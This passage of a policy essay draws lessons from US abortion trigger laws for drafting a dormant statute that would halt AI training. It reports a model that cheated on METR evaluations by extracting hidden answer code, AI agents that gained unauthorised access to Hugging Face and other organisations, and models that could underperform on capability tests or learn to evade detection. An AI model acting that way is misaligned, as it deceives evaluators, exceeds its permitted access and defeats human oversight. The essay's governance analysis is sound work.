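| Tennessee | Defence for preventing death or serious, irreversible injury | 2023: became an exception, and ectopic and molar pregnancies left the ban; 2025: the law named further conditions |
| Texas | Exception for life-threatening conditions | 2023: added a defence for ectopic pregnancy and for waters breaking too early; 2025: danger need not be immediate |
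| North Dakota | Defence for preventing death | 2023: a new ban with exceptions for death and serious threats to health |
| Idaho | Defence for preventing death | 2023: became an exception, and ectopic and molar pregnancies left the ban |
| Kentucky | Exception for preventing death or serious, permanent organ damage | 2025: the law named conditions that doctors may treat |

Texas's ban had an exception from the start, but doctors still disagreed about how close to death a patient had to be, and a doctor who judged wrongly could face life in prison. Texas amended the statute in June 2025, nearly three years after the ban began, to say that the danger need not be immediate. Part of the delay arose because the Texas and North Dakota legislatures hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so neither met in regular session between *Dobbs* and January 2023.

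South Dakota kept the 2005 text of its abortion ban, but in 2024 the legislature told the state's health department to make a video explaining to doctors what the ban allowed. This suggests that legislators thought the ban's exception was unclear, but amending the ban would have reopened the argument over what it should permit.

These defects probably arose because people check a text less carefully when they don't expect to need it soon. Hospitals have much more reason to send their lawyers to a hearing on a ban that starts next month than to a hearing on one that may never start. The laws' age has little to do with the defects. Tennessee's law was three years old when it took effect and Texas's was one, while South Dakota's is the oldest of the thirteen and its wording has not changed.

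Indiana and West Virginia, which passed ordinary bans within three months of *Dobbs*, offer some support for this. Both bans had medical exceptions from the start, and West Virginia's named ectopic pregnancy. Both also had exceptions for rape and incest, which only four of the thirteen trigger laws had. Two states aren't many, and their legislatures may have been more moderate to begin with. Doctors in both states also complained that the exceptions were too narrow or too vague, so writing a ban after the event does not guarantee a good text.

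### Expiry dates and second votes

An expiry date is one remedy for a dormant law that may have lost the legislature's support, because the law would lapse after a fixed period unless renewed. A six-year limit would have required South Dakota, Louisiana, Mississippi and North Dakota to renew their laws, and would not have affected the nine newer ones. All four states would probably have renewed, given what their legislatures did about abortion in the 2010s. The limit would have had more effect in a state like Illinois, where the 1975 clause would have lapsed in 1981 unless a majority still wanted it.

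An expiry date also makes inaction favor a dormant law's opponents instead of its supporters. Supporters can no longer keep the law just by blocking its repeal, and opponents who can block its renewal can end it even if most legislators still support it. The law might also lapse a few months before the event it was meant for, although legislators who could see the event coming would have a strong reason to renew it.

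Legislators could instead re-enact the law at regular intervals, perhaps after each election. This would keep its democratic support more current, but they would have to repeat the same fight every few years. It would do less to improve the text. North Dakota's legislature reworked its trigger law in 2019 but changed only the activation procedure, and left the narrow defences that caused trouble in court four years later. Rereading a dormant law reveals little about how its exceptions will work, because there are still no patients or prosecutions to learn from.

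Aceves argues that if there is any doubt about a trigger law's legitimacy, the state should have to pass new legislation after the triggering event. A new vote would answer both the worry about consent and Wallace-Wolf's complaint about missing reasons, because current legislators would be voting and would have read the court's opinion. But it would also remove most of the point of a trigger law, because the dormant ban would be little more than a draft bill until the legislature next sat and voted.

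A vote after the event can also produce a different law. South Carolina's two chambers could not agree on a near-total ban in 2022 and settled on a limit of about six weeks in May 2023. In Nebraska, a six-week limit failed by one vote in April 2023, and legislators passed a twelve-week limit the following month. Both states had anti-abortion majorities, but they split once the law would have immediate consequences. Some of the thirteen states with trigger laws might therefore not have passed the same bans if they had voted after *Dobbs*.

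A better design may be to let the law take effect on the event and then lapse unless the legislature confirms it by the end of its next regular session. Most of the thirteen legislatures would then have voted in early 2023, with several months of evidence from doctors and hospitals. Until the vote, people would have to obey an unconfirmed law. That is a serious drawback for an abortion ban, because a woman who cannot get an abortion during those months cannot get one afterwards either. A company that had to suspend AI training for the same period would lose time and money, but could start again if the legislature voted no. The period could also be short if the legislature was already sitting, as Arizona's was when it repealed the 1864 ban in 23 days.

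## What could serve as the triggering event for an AI halt?

The thirteen states could tie their abortion bans to a Supreme Court ruling, but no court rules on whether AI has become too dangerous to develop further. A dormant AI halt statute, which would stop specified training once a stated event occurred, would need a different kind of trigger, such as a test result, a company's announcement, an accident or an expert finding.

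### A conditional treaty and an immediate one

The closest thing to a worked-out proposal is *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, published in *Time* in late 2024. Under the treaty, the signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to escaping human control. The article builds on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had recommended in *Science* that year. These promises take effect only if someone finds a specified dangerous capability in an AI system, so they have the same structure as a trigger law.

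The article does not specify how close is too close. It leaves that to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test AI models. The only number it gives is for exemptions, which would let developers keep building more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which the article gives as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody has comparable data on losing control of an AI system, so a regulator could not tell whether a model met the standard.

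*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a procedure for pausing the development of dangerous AI models. It sets a threshold for compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Safety institutes would examine any model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they determined that the model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that its development paused.

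This procedure stops one model at a time, whereas the article proposed halting all potentially unsafe training. Existential Risk Observatory's announcement of the paper, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, still describes the treaty as a proposal "to pause AI". A statute would have to specify whether it halts a single model or all potentially unsafe training, because a developer whose model failed could otherwise start training a slightly different one.

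The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, has proposed a halt with no trigger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP as soon as it came into force. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low by current standards, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much.

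MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition would not work as a trigger, because nobody could safely confirm that it had been met. The draft avoids the problem by stating that any unauthorised development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so inspectors only have to count FLOP.

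Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting for a warning sign. Researchers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so a conditional halt may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people use it as well as what they train, which requires more intrusive measures. While governments wait, AI chips spread and states may build secret facilities. A reader of the *Time* article had made much the same objection, asking whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop".

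The *Time* article's case for waiting is mostly political. It argues that many people would not accept a pause now, because the most dangerous systems may be a long way off and current AI does a lot of good. But a technical breakthrough could shorten the wait to months, so the rules need to exist beforehand. Scher and colleagues concede that there is not yet the political will for their own agreement, and suggest reaching it in stages as support grows. In practice, their halt would also have to wait until politicians changed their minds. A conditional law could use whatever support exists today, but if its drafters set the trigger earlier to meet MIRI's objection, it would be more like the immediate halt that legislators had declined to pass.

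### Bills with the condition at the other end

No legislature appears to have enacted a dormant AI halt, and none of the main AI bills before Congress in November 2026 seems to contain one. The closest in substance is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 23 September and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the House the next day, but its condition would end the pause rather than start it. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would immediately pause development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules.

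The bill's condition therefore ends the halt instead of starting it. An administration that liked the pause could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, whereas official delay under a dormant statute would help the companies. Both versions of the bill are in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress.

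The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. This would be an ordinary prohibition in force from the start, though it may look dormant because superintelligence does not exist yet. Someone would still have to decide when a system fell under the ban, and the definition raises the same problems as a trigger condition. The sponsors' early summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance. The Standard describes the introduced bill as covering AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. A system that only matched human abilities would meet the earlier definition but not the later one. Lawmakers in Britain have also proposed banning the development of superintelligent AI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

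Two other bills from July 2026 would give officials emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to act against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

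These powers depend on a future danger, but when it arises, an official rather than Congress decides whether training must stop, much as Wyoming's governor had a choice after a favourable report. In a dormant halt statute, Congress would already have made that decision, and the official would only establish whether the triggering event had happened.

### A measured capability

Using a test score as the trigger, which looks like the most objective option, would require somebody to measure what an AI model can do. Illinois's Medicaid law also used a numerical trigger, a federal share below 90%, but the federal government sets and publishes that number itself.

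Suppose a statute halted training once any model reached a "time horizon" of 24 hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses this measure for software work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A 24-hour threshold would be near the top of the range these tasks can measure.

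METR (2026) reported in June that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Estimate above 24 hours? |
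|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A statute could settle the scoring by naming the standard method, but that method's interval runs from 5 to 40 hours and so includes the threshold. The drafters would also have to choose between the best estimate and one end of the interval. GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered the halt under both of the first two methods if only part of the interval had to lie above 24 hours, but under neither if the whole interval had to.

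The standard method also lowers a model's score for every detected attempt to cheat. A model that breaks the rules more often therefore looks further from the threshold, although most people would find it more worrying. Counting the attempts as successes errs in the other direction, because it credits a model with days of software work when it only found the answer.

METR relied on its judgement instead. It looked at other test results that OpenAI had shared and at the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the existing frontier and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion is probably sounder than any of the three numbers, but it is an expert's opinion, not a measurement that could trigger a statute.

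Test scores also become outdated quickly, which matters for a law that may lie dormant for years. OpenAI's next model, Astra, scored 100% when the company assessed it that summer on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. If a legislature had written ExploitBench into a statute, the law would have relied on a test that OpenAI no longer trusted.

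Compute is easier to measure than capability, but a fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, developers could match a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP with about 4 × 10²³, less than half a percent as much. A dormant law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not be triggered by the new model.

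In principle, chips could apply a capability trigger without any official having to act. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would require regular tests during training and halt training if the model exceeded a threshold. But a developer could train the model to do badly on the tests, and the paper calls preventing this a very difficult open problem.

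### A developer's own declaration

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and some have already defined their own danger levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber capability. A statute could take effect when a developer declares that a model has reached the Critical level.

OpenAI made its declaration about Astra in two steps. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that Astra met it. A statute triggered when a developer confirmed the danger would therefore have taken effect 25 days later than one triggered when the developer could no longer rule it out. The earlier date is slightly uncertain, because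 the 7 August post says the company reached its conclusion "last night", while OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates the determination to 7 August.

A halt triggered by OpenAI declaring Astra Critical would have come after the weeks when OpenAI itself thought a pause was necessary. OpenAI paused some of its work that summer, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment, which it paused for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, but OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, four days before the declaration. The halt would therefore have stopped a run that had just resumed under new safety requirements.

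OpenAI had also written its threshold for its own use. A model can meet it by finding unknown flaws and building working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The evidence OpenAI published on 1 September included successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. That was enough for OpenAI under its own policy, but a company trying to avoid a legal halt could question whether two systems are "many" and whether a browser is "critical".

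The larger problem is the incentive. Under OpenAI's policy, the Critical level called for stronger safeguards, and in the same post that announced it the company judged those safeguards good enough for release. Declaring the level delayed Astra but did not stop it. If the same words had halted all large-scale training, OpenAI would have had good reason to run more tests before saying anything. The certifiers of 2022 mostly wanted the abortion bans to start, whereas a developer would be certifying against its own business. (A developer that had fallen behind might see it differently, if its declaration would also stop its rivals.)

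A developer's denial is no easier to check. Some researchers worry about AI speeding up AI research, so a statute might take effect once AI had doubled the pace of research at a leading company. In September 2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, reported that by its own assessment AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its research pace. To check this, an outsider would need the company's internal records, a rule for how long a doubling must last to count as sustained, and an estimate of how fast the same staff would have worked without AI. Anthropic may well be right, but whether a statute with that condition took effect would have depended on the company's own report.

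### A serious incident

An accident has one clear advantage as a trigger, because it usually affects someone other than the developer, and that person can report it. In the summer of 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company.

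It is hard to say how serious an incident would have to be to trigger a halt. If the condition were unauthorised access by an AI system to another organisation's computers, at least five incidents at three developers would have met it within a few months, but none would have met a condition of mass casualties. Sanders thought the 2026 incidents showed the need for a halt, though others could reasonably see them as faults in test environments that the companies have since been fixing. Meta's model got onto the internet because of a misconfigured test, and OpenAI believes its ordinary production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The statute would also have to specify whether a crime counts if a person used AI to commit it.

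Legislators may find it easier to act on an incident than on a test score. Scholefield and colleagues note that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, which is partly why they want companies to be required to report incidents. OpenAI's pause gives this view some support, but the company cited both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, so the incident alone may not explain the pause.

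But an incident trigger works only if small accidents come before the catastrophe. MIRI holds that a superintelligence must not escape control even once, and a law that waited for that event would be useless. A period without incidents would not be reassuring either. METR sees GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour as a good sign about OpenAI's ability to catch problems. It would worry more if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection.

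### A finding by an expert body

A panel of experts could weigh all of this together. It could examine METR's three estimates and the reasons for them, question OpenAI's staff about Astra, and ask what the Hugging Face break-in revealed. It also would not be tied to an outdated test. This is why the Observatory's treaty relies on safety institutes, and expert judgment is the most plausible of the four triggers.

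It is hard to decide what to ask the experts. Whether a risk is "unacceptable" depends partly on how much danger the public should bear, which a legislature normally decides. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers requiring countries to get approval from a council of experts before relaxing limits on AI. It notes that a government and the council might disagree because they weigh mass unemployment differently against the danger of rogue AI, or because one is more cautious than the other. The same disagreements would arise over starting a halt. Asking only about loss of control would help, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls even that idea of safety "somewhat nebulous".

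The burden of proof matters at least as much. Scholefield and colleagues want institutes to be "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", but in their next sentence the duty to pause arises only if institutes determine that it does. On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, but had not confirmed it either. If an institute had been in the same position, the first test would have stopped development because the institute was not convinced that Astra was safe, while the second would have let development continue because the institute could not determine that Astra was dangerous.

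Current science makes it hard to meet either test. The UK's AI safety institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Danger is also hard to prove. Righetti argues, as summarised by Scholefield and colleagues, that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, answering questions about biology is much easier than helping an amateur make a weapon. He suggests first identifying what evidence would persuade policymakers, then designing a test to produce it, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. That would suit a dormant statute, since legislators could agree on the decisive result before anybody knew it. They would still need a separate test for each danger, and could not foresee every danger.

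### Could a finding be as definite as a judgment?

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Dobbs* was an unusually convenient event for the abortion trigger laws to depend on, because it was public, it had a definite date, and no abortion provider controlled the outcome.

AI evidence has none of these features by default. A capability has no obvious date, because a model may have it for weeks before a test reveals it. Experts can disagree about the result, as METR's three figures show. And developers hold most of the evidence. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve METR's report. METR understood the review to be about protecting secrets, and did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise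 as robust formal oversight.

Supporters of a conditional halt can fairly reply that a statute could take effect when a named public body publishes a finding, rather than when the danger itself arises. Anyone could then check whether the finding exists and its date. President Madison's proclamation of 1810 worked this way, since merchants only had to know that he had issued it, whatever France was really doing. Developers would likewise only have to read the finding, and experts could argue about time horizons before publishing it.

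This solves the problem of the date, and a well-drafted finding could be clearer than *Dobbs*, which had a separate opinion and judgment. But the finding could still be wrong. When five justices overruled *Roe*, their decision itself ended the right, so no later evidence could show that they had been mistaken about whether *Roe* was still law. An institute that finds a model dangerous is making a factual claim about the model, which a better test might disprove a month later. Companies with a lot of money at stake would have a strong reason to commission that test.

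A safety institute's finding would also depend on evidence held by developers. The justices did not need anything from abortion providers to overrule *Roe*, but safety institutes need access to models, training records and internal test results. Scholefield and colleagues note that developers often provide information voluntarily. A company risks little by doing so when the result is only a report. It would have much less reason to cooperate if the same information could lead to a halt in its training, so the finding could be as independent as a court's judgment only if the law gave the institute a right to the evidence.

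## What would this record change in the text of a dormant AI halt statute?

A legislature that chose a public body's finding as its trigger would still have to decide how the finding becomes a legal duty to stop training. The abortion laws offer four ways of doing this, and they lead to very different dates. The following clause is invented, and so is the institute in it:

> While this section is in force, no person may train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This section comes into force when the National AI Institute publishes a signed finding that a model, in a test the Institute ran, copied itself to an outside computer and kept running there without human help.

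### One finding, four start dates

Suppose the Institute publishes its finding on Friday 5 March 2027. A developer's training run above the limit began on 1 February and is due to finish on 14 April. The table compares the clause as written, which is automatic, with three other designs, assuming that each step takes as long as it did in 2022.

| Activation design | Steps after the finding | Training must stop | Where a lawsuit could intervene |
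|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, as in Kentucky | None | 5 March | Only once the halt has begun |
| Certification plus ten days, as in Mississippi | A cabinet secretary certifies on 8 March | 18 March | During the ten days |
| Chain of officials, as in Wyoming | The attorney general reports on 1 April, and the president certifies on 2 April | 7 April | After the report, or in the five days after certification |
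| Thirty days after a final order, as in Texas | The Institute issues a final order on 6 April, if nobody objects | 6 May | While the Institute considers objections, and in the thirty days |

The automatic design stops the run with 40 days left, the Mississippi design with 27, and the Wyoming design with 7. Under the Wyoming design, the developer could still finish in time by doing 40 days of work in 33, which would take about a fifth more computing power if the run's speed rose in proportion to that power. Under the Texas design, the run would finish 22 days before the halt without speeding up.

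The Texas date is also the least reliable. Nobody asked for a rehearing in *Dobbs*, but a developer with an expensive run at stake would surely object. If the Institute took until 1 September to deal with the objections, the halt would start on 1 October. Filing an objection is enough to delay the halt under the Texas design, whereas in the other three designs a lawsuit delays it only if a judge blocks it.

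An automatic halt might not last long, since judges soon blocked three of the seven abortion bans that took effect the day Roe was overturned. A developer might find it harder to get an injunction, because its losses would be mostly financial. The supreme courts of Kentucky and Utah disagreed about whether harm to a clinic justified one.

### The finding

The statute should specify which one document starts the halt, where the Institute must publish it and at what hour the halt begins. North Dakota's ban lost its first start date because the attorney general relied on the wrong document, and an AI finding could come in even more versions, such as a draft for the developer to check, a summary, a technical report and a correction. Waiting for the specified document would delay the halt. If the Institute saw the model copy itself on 1 February but was not ready to sign a finding until 5 March,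 training would stay lawful for more than a month.

Texas's trigger law shows why drafters should separate a delay for finality from a delay for notice. The law waited for the Supreme Court's judgment, which secured finality, and then for another thirty days, which only added notice. FOX 7 Austin's *Roe v Wade Supreme Court decision official* instead explained the thirty days as a way to make sure that no appeal or rehearing was still possible. An AI statute could include either delay without the other.

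A rule for partial fulfilment is harder to draw from the record. *Dobbs* overruled *Roe* completely, so no court had to interpret "in part", and any lesson here is an inference. But AI tests will often give partial results. A model might copy itself in two attempts out of fifty, or only after a tester gives it a password. If an AI statute applied "to the extent permitted", as the Texas ban did, developers would have to decide for themselves how much to halt.

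Louisiana's legislators had a better idea in 2022, when they wrote a more limited ban to take effect if the Supreme Court issued a more limited ruling. An AI statute could halt all large runs if the model succeeded without help in at least five of fifty attempts, and halt only those of the model's developer if it succeeded in one to four. The Institute would have to state in its finding which rule applied. Having two thresholds would give lawyers more boundaries to argue over and give an institute under pressure an easy compromise.

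The standard also has to survive a delegation challenge. A Kentucky trial judge blocked a trigger law partly on that ground, although no higher court decided whether he was right. The safest course is for legislators to write the compute limit and the test themselves, so that the Institute only reports a result.

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a House bill, the secretary of the new AI department would adjust the compute threshold every year, according to The Standard. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* describes the secretary's authority over the criteria as exclusive. Federal courts would probably accept this arrangement if the act explained what the adjustments were for. A state court with a stricter test might not, because the secretary would be redefining a crime.

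A fixed number goes out of date. In *Dynamic Legislation*, Kysar (2019) examines laws that adjust themselves by criteria set in advance, such as tax brackets that rise with inflation. She thinks such laws can overcome a legislature's inertia without deferring too much to agencies. But they are often hard to design because legislators need the information at the start. She finds them most promising where somebody can develop a numerical index, but there is no agreed index of how dangerous AI is.

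Legislators could still write a formula for the compute limit. If the limit fell by a factor of three each year, in line with the estimate cited in MIRI's draft agreement, it would drop from 10²⁶ to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in two years without a decision by any official. If that estimate was too high, though, the halt would eventually cover runs no more capable than those it was meant to allow.

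### The certifier

A separate certifier may be unnecessary. The Institute's signed finding already gives developers a dated public document, which is the main benefit certification gave doctors in Mississippi. A second official might catch a mistake, but might also fail to act.

If legislators want a certifier anyway, they should write that the official "must" certify by a set deadline if the finding meets the statute's terms. Wyoming's statute used "may" for its governor, and Mississippi's set no deadline for its attorney general. Every certifier in 2022 acted, so we can only infer what would have happened if one had refused.

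Missouri protected its law by letting the governor or the legislature give notice if the attorney general did not. Congress probably could not copy the whole arrangement. Wallace-Wolf discusses *INS v. Chadha*, in which the Supreme Court struck down the House's power to veto certain deportation decisions because the Constitution required both chambers to act and the president to have a chance to veto. Notice from Missouri's legislature involves both chambers, but a similar resolution in Congress that started a halt without going to the president would still deny the president that chance. Sending it to the president would give a reluctant administration another opportunity to block the halt.

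A better substitute would be to treat the official's silence as certification. If the official neither certified nor published reasons for refusing within seven days, the halt would begin on the eighth day. None of the thirteen abortion laws had such a rule. The rule would guard against delay, but it could also start a national halt because an understaffed office missed a deadline.

The choice of certifier matters more for AI than it did for abortion. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that President Trump has announced plans for an AI Force and an AI czar, and that in June he set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. The Los Angeles Times reports that Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight, so an official he could fire, such as the AI czar, would have little reason to certify.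 Developers could also leave the voluntary process if its results might stop their training. A more independent certifier would be safer, though Congress has limited power to protect officials from dismissal.

### Wrong and missing certifications

A North Dakota judge ruled 21 days after the clinic sued, and one day before the ban was due to start, that the certification was premature. An AI statute could require similarly fast review by naming one court and giving it 21 days to rule. It could also state whether the halt continues in the meantime. Without a rule on that, a halt might stop and restart repeatedly, as Louisiana's ban did.

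A faster review would be shallower. Judges would have only three weeks to understand a disputed AI test, so they would probably ask only whether the Institute had used the required method and had some evidence for its conclusion. They would catch an official who certified the wrong document, but they might miss one who misread the data.

A missing certification is harder to challenge than a wrong one. A developer told to stop has an obvious injury and can sue. If the official wrongly refuses to certify, the risk falls on the public in general, and federal courts usually require a plaintiff with a more particular injury. Kentucky's providers had a similar problem when the court would not let them sue on their patients' behalf. Congress could give the Institute a right to sue, but one federal body suing another raises constitutional questions. The rule that silence counts as certification avoids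 some of these cases, because nobody has to sue an official who does nothing.

### Between the finding and the halt

In 2022, waiting periods in trigger laws gave clinics, including North Dakota's, time to treat some remaining patients and prepare to move. An AI developer could use a similar period to move its work abroad or to finish the training run that the halt was meant to prevent. Relocation is a documented response to a trigger law. Rushing to finish is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because a completed model would still exist after the deadline.

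The statute could deal with this by imposing a standstill as soon as the Institute publishes its finding. The standstill would bar developers from starting runs above the limit or adding computing power to existing ones, and would require them to keep their records and tell the Institute where they stored copies of the model. In the Wyoming version of the example, this would keep the run from finishing before 7 April.

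But a standstill is itself a small halt with no waiting period, so it would bind developers before anybody had reviewed the finding. Legislators should therefore limit it to duties that do little damage if the finding is wrong. A standstill also wouldn't stop a run due to finish before the deadline at its normal speed, as in the Texas version. Stopping that run would require a shorter waiting period.

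The drafters also need to decide what "training" includes. The Standard reports that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause in the House bill. That closes a gap in the invented clause, which would let a developer keep improving a model it had already trained. Read strictly, it could also stop a developer from repairing a dangerous fault. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the new department could order companies to modify dangerous systems or disconnect them from the internet, which would allow some repairs. A dormant statute should expressly exempt such repairs from the start, since Tennessee had to add its medical exception after its ban had begun.

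### Overlapping laws and severable parts

In Texas, an older ban made the trigger law's thirty-day wait largely useless to clinics. Legislators had deliberately preserved that ban. Their trigger act included a finding that the state had never repealed its pre-*Roe* statutes, and this finding took effect on 1 September 2021 with the rest of the act, while only the new ban waited for *Roe* to fall.

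An AI halt statute should state which law governs at each stage. If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend one company's work before the general halt began. The halt statute would need to specify whether that suspension ended with the halt or continued. Drafters cannot list laws that do not exist yet, so they would also need a general rule, such as applying the stricter law. That rule would have made Texas's problem worse, because the old ban would have overridden the waiting period.

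The Texas act also has an ordinary severability clause, which keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down any part. Such a clause could cause serious problems in an AI halt statute. The Kentucky Supreme Court pointed out that removing the trigger from the state's ban would leave an unconditional ban. Similarly, if a court struck down the second sentence of the invented clause, the limit on training would have no start condition and would probably take effect immediately, though no legislator had voted for an immediate halt.

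The statute should therefore provide that if a court strikes down the trigger, the limit is void too. The same should apply if a court strikes down an exception, because the halt would otherwise become broader. Other parts, such as the duty to keep records, can safely remain in force on their own. This recommendation relies on what the Kentucky court said about severing a trigger, although the court did not sever one. The drawback is that developers would know which sentence to attack, because defeating the trigger would end the halt.

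### Expiry, renewal and release

A dormant halt needs separate time limits for the period before the finding and the period after it. An expiry date would not be unusual. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, notes that a significant share of Congress's work consists of statutes that end on a set date unless renewed. Kysar is more wary of such dates, because approaching deadlines disrupt planning and can cause a crisis when legislators fail to agree.

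If the law expired after four years while still dormant, the lapse would cause little disruption, but supporters would have to find a majority again for each renewal. Once the halt had begun, an expiry date would favour the developers, who would have a great deal of money at stake and would only have to block renewal in one chamber. A halt with no expiry date would favour whoever wanted it to continue. The abortion record offers only indirect guidance on this choice, because the laws that kept public support varied widely in age, as did those that lost it.

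The abortion laws are even less useful as a guide to how a halt should end. The Texas act, for instance, names no event that would end the ban, presumably because legislators wanted it to be permanent. In Missouri, even after a constitutional amendment, ending the ban required a lawsuit.

Two well-known calls to stop AI development included ending conditions, and *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill against building new AI data centres, quotes both. One was for a pause of "at least 6 months" on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The other was for a prohibition on superintelligence "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe, and strong public support as well. Six months is easy to measure but has no connection to whether the danger has passed. Scientific consensus is relevant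 to the danger, but it has no set date and nobody is responsible for declaring that it has been reached.

The statute should define the end of the halt as precisely as its start. In the invented clause, the halt could end when the Institute publishes a second signed finding that a stated safeguard had prevented the model from copying itself in a stated number of attempts. The same court could review both findings. However, the Institute would be deciding whether to end a halt that its own finding had started. A safeguard might also work on existing models but fail on larger ones, which nobody could train during the halt. Legislators could allow a few supervised runs above the limit to test this, but each run would be an exception to the limit that makes the halt useful.

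### A clause that would fail

The next clause is also invented, but it borrows phrases and habits from the abortion laws and the AI proposals:

> Advanced AI training is suspended, to the extent necessary, when it is determined that an AI system poses, in whole or in part, an unacceptable risk.

Suppose the Institute publishes a summary on 5 March, reporting that a model copied itself in two of fifty attempts and that the Institute "cannot rule out" an unacceptable risk. On 8 March a cabinet secretary tells an interviewer that no halt is needed. On 15 March the Institute's director tells a Senate committee that the risk is unacceptable. A cautious developer stops training on 5 March, while a bolder rival finishes its run on 14 April.

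To punish the rival, prosecutors would have to prove that the suspension began before 14 April. But "it is determined" does not specify who decides, so the rival can rely on the secretary and prosecutors on the director. The rival can also argue that testimony is not a determination, that two successes in fifty show little risk, and that stopping this run was not "necessary". It would not have to show that its reading was the best one, because courts are reluctant to convict people who could not have known what a criminal law meant.

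This clause stops only the developer that didn't want to take a chance. Similarly, in June 2022, a Kentucky clinic turned patients away under a ban whose start date was in doubt. Under the first invented clause, neither developer would have had to guess, because a halt would have required a signed finding and would have begun the day that finding was published.

### Do lessons from abortion laws transfer?

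The most serious objection is that the officials in office in 2022 mostly wanted the abortion bans to start. A halt on AI training would face opposition from rich companies and perhaps from the administration. Clear wording can shorten arguments and deadlines can limit delay, but neither can make a government prosecute a company it does not want to prosecute. No abortion law met that kind of reluctance when it was activated, so we can't tell from the record how well the same drafting methods would work against it.

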